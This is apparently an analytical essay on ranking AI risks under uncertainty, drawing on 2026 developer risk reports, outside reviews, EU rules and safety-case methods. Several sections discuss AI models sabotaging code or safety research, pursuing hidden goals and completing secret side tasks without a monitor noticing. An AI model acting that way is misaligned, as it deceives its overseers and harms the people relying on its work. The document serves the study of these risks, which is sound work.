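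Their argument is therefore a serious problem for ranking AI against other hazards. The superforecasters estimated that AI is 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. If they overestimated the risk from AI by a factor more than 5.1 times as large as the factor for nuclear weapons, then nuclear weapons are the greater risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI risk could be too high by orders of magnitude, and no track record could show that they are wrong.

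The argument is much weaker against a comparison between two versions of one AI model. In the attack example, assessors did not need a reliable estimate of t, the probability of an attempt, as long as t was the same for both models. They needed only the probability that an attempt would succeed with each model, which researchers can study with trials and tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measuring how AI changes people's work and forecasting AI's performance on specific tasks.

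Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This resembles a robust ranking, but it gives most weight to the low end of the range. A policy that is slightly harmful if the risk is negligible but enormously beneficial if the risk is high would fail their test, even though it is the better choice under many admissible priors. They defend this asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Readers who place that burden elsewhere can agree with them about the probabilities and still prefer a different policy.

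Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe and that experts often fall back on their best guesses. The paper recommends additional tools for describing this uncertainty without stating a probability.

### Agreement from copying and shared error

Agreement among ten forecasters on a ranking is strong evidence for it only if they judged separately. Suppose each has a 70% chance of ranking two hazards correctly. If their errors are independent, unanimous agreement is about 4,800 times as probable when the ranking is right as when it is wrong. If nine of them copied the tenth, it is only 2.3 times as probable. Even a 10% chance that they all relied on one source reduces the ratio to about 3.2. Someone who started at even odds would then be only 76% sure of the ranking.

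Since nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, the institute rewarded tournament participants for predicting what the others would say. The superforecasters and AI specialists who did this best disagreed less about AI risk than the two groups did overall. Among the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, a 2.7-fold difference compared with 7.9-fold overall. These participants may have had better judgement, or they may just have known better what others thought. Only five of them were AI specialists.

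Forecasters do not seem to have copied each other much during the tournament, since the organisers found that few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about later tournaments. The published medians now give every forecaster a number to start from, so future estimates could converge without new evidence. The surveys about the biology trial show how hard it is to tell copying from a response to evidence. Parry and colleagues found that estimates of outbreak risk varied much less in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen both the trial's results and each other's answers. Showing half of them only the results would have separated the two influences.

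People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of beginners would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, so they shared the forecasters' optimism. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the work still proved much harder than they expected. A credal set built from all these estimates might have contained no distribution close to the actual success rates, so any ranking based on it could have passed the difference test and still been wrong.

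An assessor can look for this kind of error by asking people to explain their rankings. If ten experts think a model is dangerous because of the same benchmark score, they have only one piece of evidence, and the assessor should find out whether that benchmark predicts what people can do in a laboratory. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they give unrelated reasons. It also helps to record each person's ranking before any discussion and to include people from outside the field, who are less likely to make the same mistakes.

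## Comparative claims in AI risk reports and rules

AI developers and regulators already rely on comparisons of risk, but they seldom give the numbers a reader would need to check them. In April 2026 Anthropic ranked a new model as riskier than its predecessors without estimating how much riskier. In August it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because it was less sure of its assessment. European rules excuse a model from some duties if it is about as safe as an earlier one, and several companies' policies take account of the risk that other developers' models already pose. Such rules can let total risk rise a long way in small steps unless they fix the baseline.

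### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the model as apparently the company's best-aligned so far, meaning roughly that it was the least inclined to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic still rated the risk of harmful actions by the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It was considering actions inside organisations that rely heavily on the model, such as planting a flaw in critical code or distorting the results of safety research.

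The two judgements are compatible because a model causes harm this way only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses these separately. If a is the probability of an attempt and s is the probability that an attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security, then

risk = a × s

and the comparison between a new model and an old one is

(new risk) / (old risk) = (a_new / a_old) × (s_new / s_old)

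The new model is riskier if the product of the two ratios is above one. If better alignment makes an attempt half as likely, the new model is riskier only if an attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed. The ranking is robust only if the product is above one under every admissible prior. When the two ratios can vary separately, an assessor can check this by multiplying their lowest values. The ranges in this table are invented.

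| Ratio of attempts | Ratio of success | Ratio of risks | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 4 | 0.75 to 3.6 | None |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.5 to 4 | 1.25 to 3.6 | New model riskier |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.2 to 6 | New model riskier |

Anthropic doesn't give a number for either ratio when it explains its method and overall rating, but it gives reasons why each could be higher or lower. Mythos Preview is better at software engineering and cybersecurity, so it is more able to get around restrictions, but Anthropic had also improved its monitoring. The model seemed less inclined to misbehave, but people used it more and with less supervision. If it attempted something harmful a third as often per task but handled four times as many tasks, the number of attempts would rise by a third.

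Tests of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing come closest to measuring a ratio. In one test, the success rate in transcripts with long written reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. That is about a fourfold increase if the old rate was really 1%, and a 38-fold increase if it was 0.1%. In another test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus depending on the setting. A 38-fold increase in success would outweigh almost any improvement in alignment, whereas an unchanged success rate would not offset any improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its tests directly measures the actions it is worried about.

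The ratio of attempts is even harder to estimate, because "best-aligned" describes the behaviour Anthropic observed. Its belief that the model had no hidden dangerous goals rested partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic gave that experience less weight than before because the jump in capabilities was larger than between previous releases. An assessor could therefore think that the model behaved better in tests and still consider a harmful attempt more likely. For example, if the probability of an attempt from known kinds of misbehaviour fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the probability from hidden goals rose from 0.05% to 0.2%, the total would rise from 0.25% to 0.3%.

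The risk is also a sum over several routes to harm, and Anthropic considered six. If the product of the two ratios is above one for every route, the total rose however the old risk was divided among them. If the product is above one for some routes and below one for others, the change in the total depends on that division. For example, if the risk doubled on half the routes and halved on the others, the total rose only if the routes where it doubled had accounted for more than a third of the old risk.

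The list of routes had also changed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered eight for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, including sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments. It also counted honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April report excluded honest mistakes, and it set aside routes that depend on outside use because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview. If outside use had accounted for a fifth of Opus 4.6's risk, Mythos Preview's total risk would be higher only if its risk inside Anthropic were more than 1.25 times that of Opus 4.6.

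Anthropic measures the harm from sabotage by how much it would raise the probability of a later global catastrophe, and gives an increase of 50% or more as an example. If that probability is C, the added risk with a 50% increase is a × s × 0.5 × C. Assessors disagree enormously about C, but it cancels when the two models are compared, as long as sabotage by either would raise it by the same proportion. Anthropic's ranking is plausible, and any error is on the side of caution, but showing that it is robust would require a lower limit on the product of the two ratios.

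### How the ratings changed

The table shows Anthropic's published ratings during 2026. "Misalignment" here covers harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative.

| Month | Hazard | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| February | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
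| February | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April | Misalignment, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Misalignment, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August | Automated research and development | Low |
| September | Misalignment, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

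Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two versions of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. The summary of their system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, originally listed the misalignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. The official rating rose to "low" seven weeks later.

Anthropic made that change in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also said that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior staff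 had argued on both sides.

Raising a rating because of uncertainty is defensible. Suppose that "very low" means a yearly probability below one in 10,000. Someone who is 90% confident in an estimate of one in 100,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the truth is one in 1,000, has an expected probability of about one in 9,200, so a modest doubt is enough to raise the rating. But the incidents gave assessors a reason to doubt Anthropic's monitoring and testing in general, and that doubt applies to Mythos Preview as much as to Mythos 5. The April rating of "very low" and the August rating of "low" therefore do not show that the later model is riskier.

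A comparison can also still hold after the rating it relies on has changed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) noted that Opus 5 had no new worrying traits and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as very low risk. Three weeks later, the August report rated misalignment risk as low. One of the two models it focused on was Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Opus 5 may still be no riskier than Fable 5, but a reader can no longer infer from this that its risk is very low. By September, Anthropic was using the higher rating for its next models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and giving the same reason.

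The August report also divides the risk into more parts than the April one, separating known misalignment from two kinds that Anthropic might have missed. For each, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. It describes most of these in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely", which cannot be multiplied together. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found an inconsistency that follows from the words alone. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" even without the incidents.

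### A correction to the February report

The August report also corrected Anthropic's rating of the chemical and biological risk that its models posed in February, from very low to low. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that recruited them could not have screened out attackers, even less skilled ones. The Next Web reports that the February assessment had not considered these platforms.

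A model that Anthropic used to search the exchanges flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that similar undiscovered gaps are more likely than it previously thought.

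The omission affects some comparisons far more than others. Two models that were both on the platforms without filters had the same weakness, so the ranking between them probably stands. The omission does distort a comparison of February with May, because Anthropic closed the gap between those months. Anyone who compared the published February rating with a later rating of "low" would conclude that the risk had risen. With the corrected February rating, there is no change, and the risk on the contractor platforms fell.

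### METR's reviews of the automated research ratings

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned another of the February ratings. It reviewed the section on automated research and development, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and objected to the rigour of the overall argument and to how Anthropic had interpreted its results on the use of its models. METR kept the finding in an updated version of the review. A poorly supported rating can still be correct, but it is a poor baseline for assessing later models.

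METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the August section. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because models can cross a capability threshold while the risk is still low.

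By then Anthropic was finding it harder to compare the models' research abilities, and it said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Two models that both get nearly full marks on such a test look equal even if one is far more capable. Other measures still showed differences between the models. Mowshowitz cites a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On the company's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Both measures rank Model 2 higher but give very different impressions of the gap. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the researcher test, more than Mythos 5, so a newer model is not always more capable.

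An outside review's terms also affect how much weight it deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR had much wider access and was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

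### Comparisons by OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI used comparisons to assess the risk of publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold for both hazards. They also compared it with models anyone could already download, and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities available but did not advance them substantially.

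These comparisons support different conclusions. The comparison with o3 puts an upper limit on the new model's capabilities, provided that OpenAI was right about o3's. It does not by itself limit the risk, because OpenAI could monitor and block o3's users on its own servers, and nobody can do that with a downloaded model. The comparison with other downloadable models avoids this problem because those models also lack these protections. But it shows only that the increase in risk is small, not how dangerous the existing models are.

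Meta compared its Llama 3 models with a baseline of no AI model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes trials in which participants planned a biological or chemical attack, some with the internet alone and others with the model as well. Meta found no significant benefit from the model. Like the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, these trials may have been too small to detect a real effect. The baseline is still useful because it does not become more dangerous each time a company releases a model.

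### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, bases a formal exemption on a comparison between models. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk.

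The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which the Code assumes if the developer built it. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

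- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

Developers also have to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to commission independent evaluations of that risk, give outside evaluators access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model.

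Under these conditions, a developer can rank two models without estimating any probabilities. If the new model is no worse on any factor that contributes to the risk, its risk is no higher under any prior, because the unknown factors are the same for both models. However, many safer models do not qualify. A model that is slightly more capable but has far better safeguards might halve the risk and still fail the benchmark condition. Mythos Preview could not have qualified with Opus 4.6 as its reference. Opus 5 would have been a better candidate with Fable 5 as its reference, but "not more capable overall" is a weaker claim than scoring no higher on any relevant benchmark.

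How reassuring the comparison is depends on how safe the reference model is. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, so the exemption may rest on a level of risk that nobody has established. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe and loses its status, the developer has six months under the Code to find another or to carry out the work it skipped. Anthropic's corrected February rating shows why such a rule is useful.

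### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's marginal risk, the amount it adds to the existing risk, depends on which models attackers can already use. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 0.1% if attackers have no capable AI model and 1% if they have at least one. The first capable model adds 0.9 percentage points. If four more developers then release equally capable models, each adds nothing. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce the risk, although withdrawing all five would reduce it by 90%.

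In February, Anthropic committed to reporting both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. Under this definition, none of the five developers in the example can use the other four to excuse its own risk. With all five models on the market, each developer's marginal risk is zero, but its absolute risk is the full 1%. Mowshowitz welcomes the use of both measures in the August report. However, the summary table in the February report has one rating for each hazard and does not label it as marginal or absolute.

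Other companies have written marginal risk into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserves its highest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this wording removes a model from the category as soon as a rival's model enables the same scenario.

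A standard that sounds absolute can contain an unstated comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using their models, but it does not specify a baseline. A developer might have to explain a large increase if the baseline is a world without AI, but almost none if it is a world that already contains the developer's previous model.

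### How small increases add up

If a rule lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the one before, twenty releases can multiply the risk by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, even when every comparison is correct and robust.

| Largest increase per release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
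| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |

Anthropic released at least six new models or pairs of models between February and November 2026. At that pace, twenty increases, one per release, would take about three years.

A rule against any increase does not prevent drift if small increases are hard to detect. If an evaluation can detect only differences of 20% or more, each model can be 15% riskier than the last and still pass as "no riskier". After twenty such increases, the risk is about 16 times as high. Verbal ratings can hide drift too. If "very low" covers a tenfold range, a developer that starts at the bottom of that range can increase the risk by 10% twenty-four times without changing the rating. So Anthropic could have repeated "very low, but higher than for previous models" for years without contradicting itself.

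Competitors can together produce the same drift. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If both use the full 10%, the risk of each developer's models rises by 21% from one release to its next.

Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor cancels more of the uncertainty than comparing it with an older one, because the two have more in common. It also saves developers work, since a new report only has to cover what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment risk update for Anthropic's November models as a "delta", a statement of changes. However, to find the total change since the last full assessment, a reader has to combine every delta since then.

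### The case for marginal standards

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

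Suppose, for example, that four developers have equal shares of the market. The careful one adds one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and each of the others adds four in 10,000, for a total of 13 in 10,000. If the careful developer stops and its customers split equally among the other three, each of those adds 5.3 in 10,000 and the total rises to 16 in 10,000. A rule that forced the careful developer to stop because one in 10,000 was too high would therefore increase the overall risk.

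The conclusion depends on how the careful developer affects the others. If competing with it leads them to release models sooner or test them less, some of their risk is due to its presence. In the example, if its participation makes each competitor more than 25% riskier, total risk would be lower without it. A calculation of marginal risk that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed omits this effect, and the developer making the calculation has an interest in assuming the effect is small.

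All four developers can also use the argument at once. Each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, while the total risk remains far higher than any of them would choose. Anthropic's answer is that outside bodies should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Marginal risk can therefore be a poor basis for a regulator's decision even when it is a sensible one for a single company's, because a regulator can restrict all the developers together.

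### Fixing the baseline

The most direct way to prevent drift is to compare every new model with the same reference. If the limit is 10% above that reference, the risk can rise by only 10% in total, however many models follow. The EU's provision appears to work this way. A reference model has to predate the Code or have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the exemption cannot become the reference for the next one. A developer can move to a more dangerous reference only if that model has completed a full assessment.

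Anthropic uses fixed baselines in two of its thresholds. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, so later models do not make the threshold harder to reach. For automated research, Anthropic asks whether AI progress is twice as fast as it was, or would have been, without significant help from AI. The fastest earlier rate counts only if it lasted for at least three generations of models. If each year were compared only with the one before, AI could gradually double the rate of progress over several years without the change ever looking dramatic.

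A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Attackers and defences in 2030 will differ from those of 2023, so comparing the two years' risks would mix the effect of the models with that of other changes. An assessor can avoid this by asking how dangerous the old model would be if people used it today, under the same circumstances as the new one. The developer would then have to keep the old model and run new tests on it, especially once the original tests no longer distinguish between models. Comparing each model with its predecessor is still worthwhile, since that comparison is more precise and will catch a sudden jump.

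Regulators could instead limit the cumulative increase, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it tracks the combined effect of changes to a reactor. If twenty releases may together raise the risk by no more than 50%, each can raise it by only about 2% on average. A developer that uses up its allowance early would have to reduce the risk elsewhere or show that the total is acceptable. This works only if someone can measure increases as small as 2%, which current evaluations of catastrophic risk cannot do. Regulators would therefore find it hard to avoid periodic full assessments of the level of risk, even though assessors disagree most about that level.

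Neither remedy helps if the developer can change the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should need much stronger reasons to rewrite a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

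## Writing a comparative conclusion into a risk report or safety case

A risk report can rank two models without estimating how dangerous either one is, as long as readers can see what the ranking depends on and which questions it leaves unanswered. Climate scientists already have rules for reporting the direction of a change when they know little about its size. A safety case can also rest on a comparison, but it then needs a separate argument that the baseline is acceptable.

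### Graded reporting in climate assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. Its authors know some quantities well and others barely at all. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) proposed six grades of precision. Authors start at the most precise grade and move down until they reach one they can defend. The IPCC's own *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains a similar scale with lettered criteria.

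| Grade | 2010 criterion | What authors report | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | F | A probability for every range of values | The shape of the distribution and its extremes |
| Bounds | D | A lower and an upper limit | Why values outside the limits are unlikely |
| Order of magnitude | C | A rough size | The assumptions behind it |
| Expected sign | B | A direction | Why they do not expect the opposite |
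| Ambiguous sign | A | Both possible directions | The arguments for each |
| Effective ignorance | A | That they do not know | Why any expectations they have are weak |

Criterion E covers cases where authors can give a probability for one event or range, but not a full distribution.

Kandlikar and colleagues applied their grades to an IPCC chart of the factors warming or cooling the planet. Scientists knew the effect of greenhouse gases well enough to give a full distribution. For sulphate particles, they could at least say that the effect was probably cooling. Estimates for mineral dust ran from cooling to warming, so it probably belonged under "ambiguous sign", although the chart showed a range for it that looked like defensible limits.

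Comparisons are especially useful on this scale. A single model's risk cannot be negative, so the two sign grades don't apply to it, and authors who cannot defend even an order of magnitude can report only ignorance. But the difference between two models' risks can be positive or negative, so the same authors may still be able to report its sign.

"Expected sign" is a weaker standard than a robust ranking. Kandlikar and colleagues require only that the arguments for one direction be much more compelling than those for the other, whereas a robust ranking must hold under every admissible prior. The IPCC's "likely" is a third standard, which requires a probability of at least 66%. The trial of novices in biology gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps, which would qualify as "likely" but does not produce a robust ranking. A risk report should therefore specify which standard its ranking meets.

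Under criterion B, authors also state their confidence in the direction, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. They must support this rating with a "traceable account" that describes the evidence and how they weighed it. Kandlikar and colleagues had objected to separating confidence from probability, because it makes no sense to say there is a 99% chance of rain and then express low confidence in the forecast. The 2010 guidance mostly avoids this problem by reserving probabilities of events and full distributions for findings in which authors have high confidence.

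The rules are still in use, and an IPCC background paper (2026) describes formal systems for grading evidence as complementary to them. But Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes complaints that authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tries to make confidence ratings easier to trace by tying them to systematic reviews. AI developers who borrow the grades should expect similar trouble with words such as "low" and "moderate".

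### What to disclose

A direction alone gives readers too little to judge a ranking or use it safely. Each item in this table prevents a specific mistake.

| What to disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The two options, including their versions, safeguards and users | Readers apply the ranking to another version, such as one without filters |
| The harm and the period | Readers mistake fewer failures per task for less harm per year |
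| The credal set and who chose it | Authors obtain a ranking by quietly leaving out priors that would reverse it |
| The inputs that both options share, and why | Authors cancel an unknown that actually differs between the options |
| The smallest difference | Readers treat a trivial difference as an important one |
| The break-even ratio or breakdown point | Readers who doubt an input cannot tell whether their doubt matters |
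| The range of levels | Readers take "less risky" to mean "safe" |
| The pairs that remain unranked | Readers assume that unranked options are equally risky |
| The decision that the ranking should support | Managers use a ranking meant for scheduling tests to approve a release |

Authors should give the smallest difference as both a ratio and a probability, because either can mislead by itself. In the attack example, model B is at least 1.5 times as risky as model A, which sounds substantial, but the smallest difference in yearly probability is only one in two million.

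A break-even ratio is more useful when the doubt is about one input, such as how attractive each model is to attackers. The breakdown point measures how much doubt about the priors it would take to change a ranking. It is more useful when the doubt is more general, as long as authors say which part of the prior they allowed to be wrong.

Disclosing unranked pairs also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with five models has ten pairs to compare. If only two have a robust ranking and the report mentions only the more flattering one, readers will overestimate how much the developer knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge. Similarly, a risk report should not call two models "similar in risk" just because nobody could rank them.

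### A model statement

Suppose a developer asks a panel to compare models A and B using the numbers from the attack example. The panel, its confidence ratings and a third model, C, are invented here to complete the statement.

> Model B, as the developer currently offers it with all safeguards running, poses a higher risk than model A, offered on the same terms, of a catastrophic attack by outside users in the coming year. B's risk is 1.5 to 3 times A's under every set of inputs that the panel considered reasonable. The regulator chose the panel, and the panel chose the inputs before seeing the results. The panel put the probability of a serious attempt at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. It has high confidence that an attempt would succeed 10% of the time with A and 15% to 30% of the time with B. It has medium confidence in its assumption that an attempt is equally likely with either model,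 which it made because both are open to the same users at the same price. If an attempt were 1.5 times as likely with A, B might no longer be riskier, and if it were more than three times as likely, A would be riskier. The panel could not estimate either risk more narrowly than 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 for A and 1.5 in a million to 3 in 1,000 for B, but B's exceeds A's by at least 1 in 2 million. The panel could not rank model C against either of them. The developer will use this ranking to decide which model to audit first, but the ranking does not show that either model is safe enough to offer.

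A press release about the same analysis might say this instead:

> Model A is safer than model B. Experts examined a wide range of assumptions, and in every case A cut the risk of a catastrophic attack by up to 67%.

The developer could defend the figure, since A's risk is between a third and two thirds of B's. But "up to 67%" omits the other end of the range, a reduction of 33%. "Cut the risk" suggests that A has made the world safer, although nobody compared A with having no model. Readers also wouldn't learn that A's risk could be 1 in 1,000 a year, or that the ranking depends on attackers being equally drawn to both models.

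The full statement is too long for a summary, which is all that many readers will read. The summary could read, "B's risk is 1.5 to 3 times A's, but either risk could be as low as about one in a million a year or as high as one in a thousand or more." This gives the ranking, the ratio and the range of levels, and the rest can go in the body of the report.

### A safety case with a comparative claim

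Suppose the developer already offers model B and wants to replace it with A. The top claim of its safety case could be: "In the coming year, model A will pose no more risk of a catastrophic attack than model B, whose risk is acceptable." This needs four subclaims:

1. **Baseline.** B's risk is acceptable. The evidence is a full assessment of B, because relying on a comparison with an even older model would let risk drift upwards.
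2. **Comparability.** An attempt is no more likely with A than with B, and A creates no new route to the harm. The evidence includes who can use each model, how they use it, and a fresh search for attack scenarios.
3. **Ranking.** An attempt is less likely to succeed with A under every admissible prior. The evidence comes from trials and red-teaming of both models.
4. **Margin.** The ranking would survive any plausible error in the second and third subclaims.

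The fourth subclaim is separate because the third could be true of a credal set that is slightly too narrow. Suppose A is cheaper than B, and reviewers suspect that this could make an attempt with A up to 1.2 times as likely as one with B. The break-even ratio is at least 1.5, so A still ranks as less risky, with at most 80% of B's risk. If the reviewers thought an attempt could be twice as likely, the ranking might not hold, and the developer would have to restrict access to A or find better evidence about attackers.

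With the attack example's numbers, the case fails at the first subclaim. If the acceptable limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, B's risk could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. To show that B meets the limit, the developer would have to establish that the probability of an attempt is below about 1 in 3,000, but the panel could not rule out 1 in 100. A's advantage over B is robust, but it doesn't help show that B meets the limit.

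The top claim also assumes that the developer withdraws B. If both models stay available, attackers can keep using B, so adding A is unlikely to reduce the risk and could increase it. If the developer instead replaced A with B, A's risk would have to be below a third of the acceptable limit, because B could be three times as risky.

### How much confidence a safety case can support

A decision-maker will want to know how likely the whole argument is to be right. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking such arguments. They assessed the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven elements, such as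 evidence that monitoring would detect the attack within one day.

If the argument needs every element to hold, there are two simple ways to combine the confidence in each:

product method: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The product method assumes that the elements are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit that holds even if they are dependent. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the elements, Barrett and colleagues got 17% from the product method and zero from the sum of doubts. To reach 95% by either method, each element would need about 99.3%, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. With both methods, writing down another uncertain step always lowers the result, so a more thorough argument scores lower. Barrett and colleagues caution that a different structure could do better, for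 example if two unrelated kinds of evidence supported the same claim.

The four-part case above has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 95% confidence in each subclaim, the doubts could add up to 20%, so confidence in the whole case is guaranteed to be only 80%. If confidence in the baseline is 60%, confidence in the whole case can't exceed 60%, however strong the evidence for the ranking. The weaker claim that A is less risky than B is easier to support because it doesn't need the baseline subclaim. With 95% confidence in each of the other three subclaims, confidence in that claim is at least 85%.

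Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these numbers are most useful for relative comparisons and "what if" experiments, and should not be trusted as absolute figures. Their example shows why, using two doubts about the argument: novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers might resist shutting the model down. Dispelling the first doubt would raise confidence in one element from 60% to 85%, and the overall figure from 17% to 25%. Dispelling the second would raise confidence in another element from 80% to 90%, and the overall figure from 17% to 20%.

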